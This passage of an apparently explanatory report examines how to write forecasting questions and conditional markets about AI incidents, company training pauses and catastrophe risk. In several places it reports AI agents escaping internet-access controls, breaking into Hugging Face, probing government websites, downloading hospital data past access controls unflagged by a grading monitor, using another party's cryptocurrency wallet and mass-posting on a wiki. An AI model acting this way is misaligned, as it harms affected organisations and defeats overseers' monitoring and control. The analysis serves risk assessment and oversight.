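- The question can resolve "yes" as soon as there is proof, but it cannot resolve "no" before December 31.
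- If no proof appears, the answer is "no". Voiding the question instead would leave "yes" as the only possible result.

The question's title should include the words "publicly known by December 31", because that is what people are forecasting. Someone who thinks an incident is 90% likely, and has a 60% chance of becoming public in time if it happens, should answer 54%. The organiser can ask for both probabilities, which would show how much staff expect to stay hidden. A longer reporting window catches more incidents but delays everyone's score, and six months seems a reasonable compromise on the evidence so far.

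### Who can supply the proof

No single source of incident reports is both fast and complete:

| Source | What it covers | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database | Mostly events that have reached the news | None |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Mainly incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, plus some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
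| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving large developers' models | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Developers' own reports | Whatever the developer finds and decides to publish | None, unless the developer sets one |
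| Outside investigators | Whatever they can find, or the developer lets them see | None |

Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so even a legal deadline of 72 hours would not have produced a report on the June wallet payment before September. Mandatory reports also go to officials, and California publishes only an anonymised annual summary, which could not resolve a question about a named company. The July attack injured nobody, so it may not have been reportable under California's AI law. The state's lawsuit relies on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

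A developer could resolve internal questions using the reports it files with regulators, if its lawyers agree. Its published reports are more useful for questions that outsiders also answer, but they depend on its willingness to publish. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a long-dormant German software wiki. The day after their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI released its first six reports under the framework within two weeks, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

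Outside investigators are more independent, but they may see only part of the evidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the period from July 7 to 13, although the first warning signs came earlier. In November it announced a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to its internal systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. If such a group finds nothing, a resolver should treat that as evidence only about what the group was allowed to examine.

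Sources can also disagree about whether an incident happened. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports Transluce's finding that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of any impact. Transluce's finding might be enough to resolve a question about attempted intrusions "yes", but not one about successful intrusions.

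A reasonable standard of proof accepts the developer's own confirmation, a regulator's or court's finding, or an outside investigator's report that the affected organisation supports. An allegation in a lawsuit should not be enough. California makes its claims "based on information and belief", and a court may take years to test them. The figure of 80 is harder to judge because the state presents it as OpenAI's own admission. The criteria could accept an admission that a regulator publishes if the company does not deny it within 30 days.

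### Counts and rates

The answer to a question about how many incidents a company will have next year depends on what counts as one incident. The July attack could count as one incident, 700 or 17,600, depending on whether the resolver counts attacks, agents or actions. The most sensible rule is probably to count all actions that share a cause and a target as one incident.

The number also depends on when companies disclose incidents. OpenAI's page had 19 incidents by mid-October. Most were from May or June, but plotting them by publication date would show a cluster of failures in the autumn.

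Even a complete count needs a denominator, such as agent-hours, the total time that all agents spend running. In this invented example, the count triples while the agents become safer:

| | First half of the year | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 40 million |
| Share that the developer monitors | 50% | 100% |
| Incidents found | 20 | 60 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 2.0 | 1.5 |
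| Incidents per million monitored agent-hours | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The developer ran four times as many agent-hours and monitored all of them, so it found more incidents. The same may happen at OpenAI, which has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) and all evaluations. Monitoring can also be unreliable. When an OpenAI model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, the AI model grading its work did not consistently flag the behaviour.

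An hour of hacking practice gives a model more chances to break into something than an hour of editing spreadsheets, so a developer should report incidents per agent-hour separately for different kinds of work. Outsiders rarely have these figures, so questions about rates are better suited to a company's internal question set. A question set should cover both rates and totals, because if agent-hours grow tenfold while the rate halves, there are five times as many incidents.

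### A question about power-seeking

Two of the questions from the expert interviews, on power-seeking and on AI shutting people out of civic life, scored well for informativeness and would be natural to reuse. The power-seeking question resolves "yes" if, by 2050, AI developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that they created, either by choice or because a regulator forces them to. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. (This is the cost of the system, not of disabling it.) It must also first have done at least one of the following autonomously:

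- obtained a large amount of computing power
- opened or taken over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- tried to manipulate people into acting for it
- broken into the controls of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons
- tried to spread itself, or to get round attempts by its developers or users to limit its activities
- hacked something or carried out a cyberattack

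The July attack meets most of this, but not clearly all of it:

| Requirement | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer created the system | An internal OpenAI research model was the main driver | Yes |
| It cost at least $5 million | The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Almost certainly |
| It did something on the list | The models got round controls on internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
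| The developer tried to disable or destroy it | OpenAI restricted access to the model | Unclear |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model and its actions, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports the restriction on access. Restricting access makes the model harder to use, but staff with permission can still run it. Stopping the agents might count as disabling them, but each agent was only a running copy of the model, and McCaslin and colleagues do not specify whether the "AI system" is the model or the running copy. On the public evidence, the question should probably stay open.

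The wording also allows a "yes" for uninteresting reasons. The developer must disable the system after the behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't have to be the reason. OpenAI will presumably retire the GPT-5.6 Sol family eventually for ordinary commercial reasons. Since a model in that family used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, a resolver who read the question literally could then answer "yes". The same could happen with any model that hacked a practice target because its testers told it to.

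A tighter version would be: "By December 31, 2027, will an AI developer permanently stop all use of a model, including internal use, and publicly give the model's unauthorised actions as a main reason?" The resolution criteria should exclude routine retirement, access restrictions and shutdowns of individual agents. A companion question could cover restrictions lasting at least 30 days, since a developer is much more likely to restrict a valuable model than to stop using it permanently.

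### A question about administrative disempowerment

The second question resolves "yes" if AI systems cause any one of these restrictions in a single country by 2030:

| People lose access to | Minimum scale | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| Their money | At least 1% of the population lose access to all or a non-trivial part of their assets, or domestic entities lose access to assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | One year |
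| Voting, in a liberal democracy | At least 5% of voting-age citizens cannot vote, or have their votes thrown out | One national election |
| Travel | Over 3% of residents, through travel bans or the loss of documents such as passports and driving licences | Three months |
| The internet, or legal parts of it | Over 10% of the population | Three months |
| Certain types or areas of housing or jobs | Over 5% of citizens, through legal restrictions | One year |

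For the first row, an organisation in the country must have deployed or contracted the AI systems. The July attack is far below all of these thresholds.

The expert who suggested the question had in mind a harmful event that met with an inadequate response, but the final criteria require neither significant harm nor a poor response. Suppose a country bans children under 16 from social media, and platforms enforce the ban with AI that estimates age from faces. If the ban shuts out more than 10% of the population for three months, the question could resolve "yes" because of a policy that most voters support.

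The financial threshold isn't far above ordinary practice either. McCaslin and colleagues note that UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime. That is about 1.2 accounts per 100 people, although some people have several accounts and many freezes must have lasted less than a year. If banks let AI make such decisions, the answer could depend on whether a clerk still had to approve each one. The thresholds are also shares of the population with no minimum number of people, so in a country of 12,000, freezing the assets of 120 people would be enough.

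The question would be closer to the expert's worry if it also required that the country have at least a million people, that the AI's decisions take effect without a person reviewing each case, and that a panel agree most of those affected had no effective way to appeal.

### Questions about how companies respond

Companies announce their responses to incidents, so reporting lag is less of a problem, but the announcements are often vague about what has changed. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) concerned a pause before 2026. It would resolve "yes" if at least one of the three companies announced a pause of all training runs "above a certain size" and cited safety reasons. A pause of any length would count. The crowd's forecast was 2.5% at one point and 0.1% in late 2025.

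The question closed a few months too early to face a real test. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Anthropic said later that month that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. If the Metaculus question had covered 2026, its wording would have applied like this:

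| Requirement | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed company announces a pause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It cites safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pause covers all runs above a certain size | Probably not | No | Unclear |

The phrase "a certain size" makes the question hard to resolve. If the company has to name a size, none of these pauses seems to count. But if the resolver can pick one, they can set the threshold just below the company's largest run, and pausing that one run is enough. On this reading, OpenAI's August announcement might resolve the question "yes", which is surely not what forecasters had in mind.

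OpenAI's September pause covered its "most capable models", a group defined by ability, not size. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for these models. The phrase "with tool-use" may apply to all three activities or only to inference (running a finished model). If it applies to all three, OpenAI could have continued a very large training run in which the model used no tools.

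California alleges that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by October 1. The Metaculus rules set no minimum length, so even a pause of an afternoon would count.

Changing "all" to "any" does not solve these problems. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) covered a pause of any model, but only if the company had detected dangerous capabilities. It resolved "no" for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in January 2025. That question would also be hard to apply to the July attack, because OpenAI already knew that its models could hack and was responding to how they had used that ability.

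Three separate questions would tell a developer more:

- Will the company stop at least one kind of training for seven consecutive days? Both August pauses would count, but the September one would not if California is right about its length.
- Will it stop all training of its most capable model, with or without tools, for 14 consecutive days? None of the three pauses clearly qualifies.
- Will it stop every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations for 30 consecutive days? This is closest to the Metaculus question, with a fixed size, and again none of the three clearly qualifies.

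Each question should require the company to give safety or security as a reason, but should not ask the resolver to judge the company's motives, because even a sincere announcement can have several causes. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the August pauses to an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies.

The criteria also need a rule for pauses that a company does not choose. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety approval. If a court granted such a request, training might stop for months even while the company insisted that its models were safe. Forecasters would learn a lot about regulation from such a pause but little about the company's own caution, so court-ordered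 pauses deserve a separate question.

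## Asking conditional questions

Even when a question about a pause or an intrusion is well written, readers must still decide how much the answer should matter. A conditional question addresses this by having forecasters estimate how probable one event is if another happens. An AI developer can ask how likely catastrophe is if a certain warning sign appears, or how likely serious harm is if the company deploys its new model.

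Conditional questions about a warning sign and about deployment are worded almost the same way, but people ask the first to learn what to believe once they see the sign, and the second to learn what deploying would cause. A conditional probability answers the first question but can be badly misleading about the second.

### Pairs of questions and cancelled trades

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which a "parent" question supplies the condition and a "child" question supplies the outcome. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves "yes" and another if it resolves "no". In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child was whether the value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion. The crowd gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling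 below that value if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that occurs. The outcome can also be a number, such as a count of incidents.

A conditional prediction market does the same with money. If a trader pays 12 cents for a contract and the condition fails, the market cancels the trade and returns the 12 cents. When the condition holds, the contract pays $1 if the outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. The break-even price is the probability of the outcome given that the trade stands. This is also true of bets that extinction would cancel, but here the designer cancels trades on purpose.

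### When only the warning sign resolves

McCaslin and colleagues' questions appeared on Metaculus in August 2024 as a series that stays open until 2100. The series contains the ultimate question about extinction, four of the most informative warning signs, and four conditional pairs that link each sign to extinction. Suppose a sign has a 2030 deadline. If it hasn't appeared by then, Metaculus will discard every forecast of extinction risk given that sign. If it has, those forecasts will stand, but nobody can score them until 2100, and then only if people survive.

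In practice, a forecaster earns a score only for predicting whether a warning sign will appear, so someone could have an excellent record and still be bad at judging what the signs mean.

The unscored half is still worth collecting. An employee who wrote in advance that a certain kind of break-in would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 3% to 10% will find it harder to dismiss the break-in when it happens. Conditional answers can also reveal hidden disagreements. As Metaculus points out, two people could agree about Bing and about Alphabet but have very different ideas of how the two are related.

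Organisers can let people practise on pairs of conditional questions that resolve soon. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) had 50 such questions over 14 months, with forecasts on both branches. A developer could ask whether it will stop training for a week by December if one of its models enters an outside system by June, and whether it will do so if none does. Scores on such pairs are some evidence of who reasons well about conditions, though people who predict a company's reactions well may be no better than others at predicting extinction.

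Forecasters who condition on a warning sign also assume that it will appear, or fail to appear, in the way they imagined. If a developer trains its next model to pass the test used to detect the sign, a "no" result may be much less reassuring than staff expected when they made their forecasts.

### Checking that the answers are consistent

Let U be the ultimate outcome and c the warning sign. A forecaster's answers should satisfy

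P(U) = P(c)P(U|c) + P(not c)P(U|not c).

The overall risk is a weighted average, so it has to lie between the two conditional risks. People easily break this rule. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who first puts U at 10%, then considers a related event, and ends up with answers that imply 13%. The following invented answers would have that result. The expert gives the warning sign a 25% chance, and puts the risk at 28% if it appears and 8% if it doesn't. The overall risk should then be

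0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 8% = 7% + 6% = 13%.

Changing any one of the four answers would remove the contradiction:

| Answer | Given | Consistent with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 10% | 13% |
| Chance of the warning sign | 25% | 10% |
| Risk if the sign appears | 28% | 16% |
| Risk if it does not | 8% | 4% |

The article proposes keeping such contradictions and treating them as information, because if thinking about an event changed someone's mind about U, the event is probably important to them. That may be right when the first answer was a snap judgement. But carelessness can produce the same contradictions, so it seems better to show the forecaster the table and ask which answer they want to change.

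An organiser has to ask for all four numbers to find the problem. The interview study's method of measuring VOI uses only three and calculates the risk without the sign, so it would have used 4% instead of the 8% the expert stated. The survey's check would also have missed the problem, because 25% × 28% is 7%, which is below the stated total of 10%. The mistake matters for choosing questions because this one would remove about 16% of the expert's uncertainty with the calculated 4%, but about 8% if the expert instead raised the overall risk to 13%.

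### Why the price is not the effect of deployment

Now suppose a developer opens a market on whether its next model will cause a serious incident if the company deploys it. Traders think there is an 80% chance that the model is safe. Deployment causes an incident in 2% of safe cases and 40% of unsafe ones. Before deciding, the company will run tests that tell it which kind of model it has. It always deploys safe models, but it deploys only a quarter of unsafe ones, perhaps because of commercial pressure. In 1,000 such cases, this is what would happen:

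| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Models the company deploys | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Incidents from those models | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Incidents if it deployed every model | 16 | 80 | 96 |

The conditional price should be 36/850, or about 4.2 cents, whereas deploying regardless of the tests would cause an incident in 9.6% of cases. A team planning for incidents under the current policy needs the 4.2% figure. But if a board took 4.2% as the risk of deployment itself and dropped the tests as an unnecessary delay, it would more than double the risk.

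Comparing the two branches can even rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose unsafe models also cause an incident in 10% of cases when the company keeps them for internal use, and safe ones never do. Every model the company holds back is unsafe, so the price of an incident if it does *not* deploy is 10 cents. Deployment, at 4.2 cents, then looks safer. But deploying every model would lead to incidents in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2% if the company held every model back.

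A conditional price can also exaggerate the effect of a decision. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight gives the example of a US president who orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The order could itself lead to nuclear war, but it would also suggest that the president is in an aggressive mood and may do other dangerous things. Similarly, if a developer deploys a model unusually early, traders may infer that it is racing a competitor and has cut back on monitoring too.

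### The debate over decision markets

In a 1999 article, *Decision Markets*, Robin Hanson proposed using conditional prices to inform decisions. He later used "futarchy" to mean a form of government in which voters choose goals and markets determine policies. His ideas for smaller trials include markets on large companies' share prices, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves. Open Philanthropy (2014) also records his suggestion that aid organisations use such markets to choose projects.

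The main objection is that conditional prices reflect correlation, not causation. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 LessWrong post by Anders_H, illustrates this with a market on whether a nuclear attack on the United States would follow Hillary Clinton's election. In the example, whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both the election and the risk of an attack, so the price links Clinton to the attack even though that link isn't causal. The market estimates P(A|B), the chance of A when people observe B, but a voter needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if someone brings B about.

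Dynomight argues that conditional prices can still mislead when they determine the decision, even though nobody's private motives then affect the choice. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and the market cancels trades on the other. If traders might learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, they should pay more for B, although it is the worse coin. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it, and its buyers receive $1 per contract. If it always lands tails, its price falls, the organiser flips A, and B's buyers get their money back.

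Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can fix this, so long as the market cancels trades when the price ends below some threshold. A trader's payout never depends on what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so those outcomes can't affect their bid. Two employees might agree about the models that the company will deploy but disagree about those it will hold back. If one thinks that 40% of the held-back models would have caused an incident and the other thinks 5%, both will still pay 4.2 cents. But the first would put the risk of deploying regardless at 9.6%, and the second would put it at about 4.4%.

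Letting the price decide also invites manipulation. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse option to win. Suppose a company will adopt whichever of two release plans has the higher price for avoiding an incident. Plan A is correctly priced at 70 cents, and Plan B is at 40 cents, but one trader knows that B should be at 60. The trader can't make money on A at its current price, and trades on B will be void if A wins. So the trader buys B and sells A until B is ahead. If nobody pushes A back up, the company adopts the worse plan, the trader keeps the cheap B contracts, and the market cancels the sales of A.

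In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in the coin example would be badly biased. He attributes the bias to a sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then uses that information to make a decision. He thinks organisers can avoid this sequence. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also calls the problem rare overall, after considering a range of possible relationships between the outcomes of keeping and dismissing a chief executive. He may be right about chief executives, but a careful AI developer creates the sequence he says organisers can avoid, because it holds confidential test results and is supposed to act on them.

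### Three ways to get closer to the effect

One remedy is to make some decisions at random. A company could roll two dice and, if both show one, decide by coin flip. The price conditional on that roll and the result of the flip cannot reflect anyone's private information. The company doesn't need to flip a coin for every decision, but traders must believe that it will follow the result when it does.

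A related method changes the payments instead. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets on whether scientific results will hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Only some studies are repeated, and the organisers choose them at random with known probabilities. If a study has a 5% chance of selection, its market pays 20 times the normal amount if it is selected and nothing otherwise. Accurate traders can therefore expect the same reward as if every study were repeated. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the selection can still favour the better-looking options, as long as it is partly random.

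This would work for the deployment example if the company used a lottery to choose which quarter of the unsafe models to deploy. Each incident among them would then count four times, and 16 + 20 × 4 gives the 96 incidents that would follow from deploying every model. But no responsible company would use a lottery to release models it believed to be unsafe. Hanson suggests a more limited version for a futarchy that considers and adopts proposals: randomly reject about 5% of those it would otherwise accept. He acknowledges that this helps only with the estimate for *not* adopting a proposal. If the company randomly held back 5% of the models it meant to deploy, the mix of safe and unsafe models among the rest would be the same, and the price would still be 4.2 cents. Randomisation is more practical when either option is acceptable, such as when choosing which of two adequate monitoring systems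 to use for the first month.

Another remedy, which Hanson recommends, is to announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand, so that traders needn't worry about information arriving later. If nobody knows when the company will be ready, it can hold a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* proposes a second layer of markets, in which people bet today on what the conditional price will be just before the decision. In its example, the economy would grow by three percentage points more if the Democrats won an election, in any circumstances. A discovery of oil would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances, so the gap between ordinary conditional prices is only 1.4 points. By election eve everyone knows whether oil has been found, and the gap is 3 points either way, so today's bets on the election-eve prices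 also give a gap of 3 points.

For the AI developer, the conditional price just before the decision would be 2 cents if traders had learned the model was safe and 40 cents if they had learned it was unsafe. The expected price is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40, or 9.6 cents, which is the right answer. This result depends on traders knowing everything important that the decision-makers know. It also requires a sensible price conditional on deployment even when the company is likely to refuse, and traders have little reason to supply one when their bets will probably be void.

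The third remedy is to give traders the decision-maker's information, or let the people who have it trade. Hanson recommended both in 2006. A developer may not want to show test results to all its staff, but it can put the possible results into the question. Staff would estimate the risk of an incident if the company deploys the model, once assuming the model passes a named test and once assuming it fails. In the example, the estimates would be 2% and 40%. Weighting them by the chances of passing and failing, 80% and 20%, again gives 9.6%.

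This seems the most practical remedy for an internal question set because it needs no lottery and gives managers the figure for whichever result they get. However, some of the bias will return if executives also act on information outside the list of results, such as a private warning from an engineer.

### What happened in trials

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, turned the coin example into a real market on the site. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that coin B rose to about 90%, as Dynomight had predicted, and that adding secondary markets didn't close the gap. The article still calls the set-up artificial, because people rarely learn the exact merits of a real policy shortly before a vote. That is less reassuring when the policy is releasing an AI model, because final safety tests may reveal much about the model shortly before the decision.

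The same article also describes a trial in which a conditional market chose Manifold's moves in rock, paper, scissors against a single opponent. Manifold won 4–3, but random moves would win half of such contests, so the result is little evidence that the market chose moves well.

Optimism, a cryptocurrency organisation, ran a much larger trial in 2025. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes how it used a play-money market to choose five of 22 projects to receive tokens, while its usual grants council also chose five from the same list. The grants were meant to increase the money that users had deposited on a group of linked blockchains. Excluding 4,122 suspected bots, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, predicting how much each project would grow over 84 days if it received a grant.

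The market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's. Two of the five choices were the same. Most of the difference came from one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market's choices also included the worst-performing project.

Its numerical forecasts were poor. Those for its five choices add up to about $239 million, while a commenter put the actual gain at about $31 million. Optimism suggests several reasons, including the lack of any penalty for inflated predictions and the chance to influence who got the grants. The trial therefore gives slight support for using such markets to rank options, but none for treating their prices as accurate estimates, which a developer would need when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

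The organisers then tested whether the grants had caused the growth. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, but only the top five received grants, so comparing projects near that cut-off is a little like running a randomised experiment. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found a statistically significant benefit from the grants, but it disappeared once the analysis included each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Still, forecasters may have picked projects that would have grown anyway, when the organisers wanted to fund projects that would grow because of the grants.

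Selection can bias forecasts even in a trivial market. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* describes market forecasts of how one man would rate five films. He rated four of them between 23 and 37, and the fifth, *Demolition Man*, 76. *Demolition Man* was the only film he had picked himself, and its rating was the closest to the market's estimate. People usually watch films they expect to like, so a forecast of his rating "if he watches it" is likely to be too high for a film that someone else makes him watch.

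### Thin trading, unlikely conditions and mental load

Cancelled trades make a market less attractive because, as the Manifold article notes, a trader could be earning 4% in a savings account instead. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, lasts a year and has a condition with a 2% chance of being met. Buying it costs 2 cents in lost interest. Even if the trader is certain that the contract will pay $1 when the condition is met, the expected profit before subtracting that interest is only 2% of 50 cents, or 1 cent, so correcting even the largest possible error in the price would lose money on average. Play money avoids the lost interest, but traders still have to spend time on a bet that will almost certainly be cancelled.

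A different contract design lets traders make better use of their money. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson splits $1 into four contracts, one for each combination of whether troops move and whether there is war. Exactly one pays out. Dividing the price of "war and troops move" by the price of "troops move" gives the conditional probability. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* recommends the same design because cancellation restricts what traders can do with their holdings. The design doesn't help much with rare conditions, though. If "troops move" costs 1 cent and "war and troops move" costs 0.3 cents, the conditional probability is 30%, and it becomes 40% if the second price rises by just 0.1 cents.

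Surveys don't need traders, but unlikely conditions also weaken the incentive to answer them carefully. If a warning sign has a 5% chance of appearing, a forecast that assumes it appears has only a 5% chance of being scored, so a forecaster may sensibly put more effort into other questions. Multiplying the score by 20 would restore the average reward, but a forecaster's ranking might then depend on one lucky answer.

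The number of estimates also grows quickly. One overall risk and three estimates for each of four warning signs make 13 numbers. Covering every combination of the four signs, as the interview study did, takes 16 pairs of estimates, and ten signs would take 1,024. It is probably better to ask for full pairs on three or four important signs, and to use combinations only for signs that forecasters expect to overlap.

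## Handling payouts that come decades late or never

Traders in a conditional market cannot use the money they stake until the market resolves, which can take decades for a question about AI catastrophe. Interest on the stakes can compensate for a long wait, but not if everyone is dead before the payout, so anyone who bets on extinction has to be paid beforehand.

### How delay distorts a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AI has not caused a catastrophe by then. Assume that any catastrophe would leave enough survivors for the winning side to collect. A trader who puts the risk at 3% and can earn 5% a year elsewhere would value the contract at 0.97 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or just under 60 cents. If that becomes the price, a reader who ignores the discounting will conclude that the risk of catastrophe is about 40%.

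The market may not produce a price. An exchange normally creates the "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" contracts as a pair, and the two buyers must together pay $1 to cover the payout. If everyone puts the risk at 3%, the pair is worth only about 61 cents today, so nobody trades. If one buyer pays 60 cents for "no catastrophe", the other has to pay 40 cents for "catastrophe", which makes sense only for someone who puts the risk at 65% or more.

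Delay tends to push prices towards 50 cents. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, explains this with a model by the economist Werner Antweiler. If an event has a 20% chance, a trader who buys at 18 cents expects to make 11%. A trader who bets against it at 22 cents stakes 78 cents and expects to make less than 3%. Traders therefore correct an unlikely event's price more readily when it is too low than when it is too high, which makes rare catastrophes look likelier than traders believe. Maresca also cites a study by Page and Clemen of over 500,000 trades on the exchange Intrade. Contracts priced at 20 or 80 cents with more than 100 days to go were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

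For months in 2025, a bet on Polymarket that Jesus would not return that year cost about 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026) point out in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that a buyer would have made about 4.2%, so the price is compatible with near certainty. From thousands of nearly certain contracts, they estimate that Polymarket traders want roughly 3% to 7% a year for locking up their money. Such contracts look more underpriced the longer they have left to run, and correcting for the delay removed 48% to 88% of this pattern. The estimated rates may be slightly too high, because some of the contracts were probably less certain than they looked.

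That range is too wide for anyone to infer a small risk from the price of a long-dated contract. If traders are assumed to want a 5% annual return, the ten-year contract's price of just under 60 cents implies a 3% risk of catastrophe. If they are assumed to want 3%, the implied risk is 20%. At 7%, the implied chance of avoiding catastrophe is 117%, which is impossible.

### Letting the stakes earn a return

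Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 for selected long-dated markets. In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket paid 4%. Interest narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the payout on the ten-year contract grew by 4% a year while the trader could earn 5% elsewhere, the contract would be worth 88 cents, which still looks like a 12% risk.

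No long-dated market has run long enough under these policies to show how well they work, so Maresca simulated 400 markets, each with ten traders played by the language model GPT-5.2. Each market's event had a true probability of 5% or 95%, and the market resolved in four days or two years. Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average pricing error, far less than the 6 points that an extended version of Antweiler's model predicted. Interest removed about 83% of the added error and raised the share of traders' wealth in the two-year markets from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets.

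These results are encouraging for two-year questions, but language models may not trade as people do, and the simulated traders had no reason to fear that the platform would fail. Even 0.72 points would be a large error for a 3% risk. Gebele and Matthes found that prices of near-certain contracts stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket. This is consistent with interest helping, but the two platforms also differ in users and fees.

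An exchange could hold both stakes in an index fund instead of paying interest. Nobody then gives up the market return by waiting, and the trader who puts the risk at 3% should pay 0.97 fund units for a contract that pays one unit if there is no catastrophe. But the fund's value may depend on the outcome. If a catastrophe would halve it, winning the "catastrophe" side is worth less, and the break-even price of "no catastrophe" rises to about 0.985 units, which implies a risk of 1.5% instead of 3%. Safe government bonds would probably cause less distortion but earn a lower return.

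Loans help traders who are short of cash but don't change what the contract is worth. Someone who borrows at 5% a year to buy the ten-year contract still can't afford to pay more than 60 cents.

Polymarket also frees some money early in markets where only one outcome can happen. Suppose ten contracts each pay $1 if the first AI catastrophe happens in a particular year. Anyone who bets against all ten is certain to win at least nine, so the platform can release $9 immediately. That raises the average price of a bet against each year to about 96 cents, but this still leaves an apparent risk of 4% for each year and 40% for all ten together.

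### Charitable stakes at Long Bets

Long Bets, a site that the Long Now Foundation launched in 2002, sends the winnings to charity. Someone pays $50 to publish a prediction, and a challenger can bet against it. Each bet runs for at least two years. Both sides stake the same amount, at least $200, and each names a charity. The stakes go into a conservative fund, and the foundation keeps half of the growth.

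The site has attracted few bets. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, counted 29 by February 2017 and blames the even odds, the poor return on stakes and a lack of upkeep and publicity. Gwern assumes that the stakes grow by 3% a year, while a donor could earn 7% in the stock market and give the money away later. A bet lasting t years then benefits the charity only if the chance p of winning satisfies

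2p × 1.03ᵗ > 1.07ᵗ.

If the payout takes two years, the probability of winning must be at least 54% for the bet to match investing the money. If it takes ten years, the probability must be at least 73%. Beyond about 18 years, investing is better even if the bet is certain to win.

In the site's most famous bet, Warren Buffett wagered that an index fund would outperform hedge funds over the ten years from 2008, with $1 million going to the winner's charity. He won, but Gwern estimates that his charity gained little more than if he had kept his stake invested, even though the original $640,000 went into a Treasury bond and later into shares of Buffett's own company instead of the site's fund.

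Mandatory even odds are a more basic problem for questions about AI catastrophe. A person who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 30% would both bet against a catastrophe at even odds, so they could not bet with each other.

### Paying the pessimist first

In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays now and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes one such bet from 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by January 1, 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI they control, but he could not collect in that case, and he says he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

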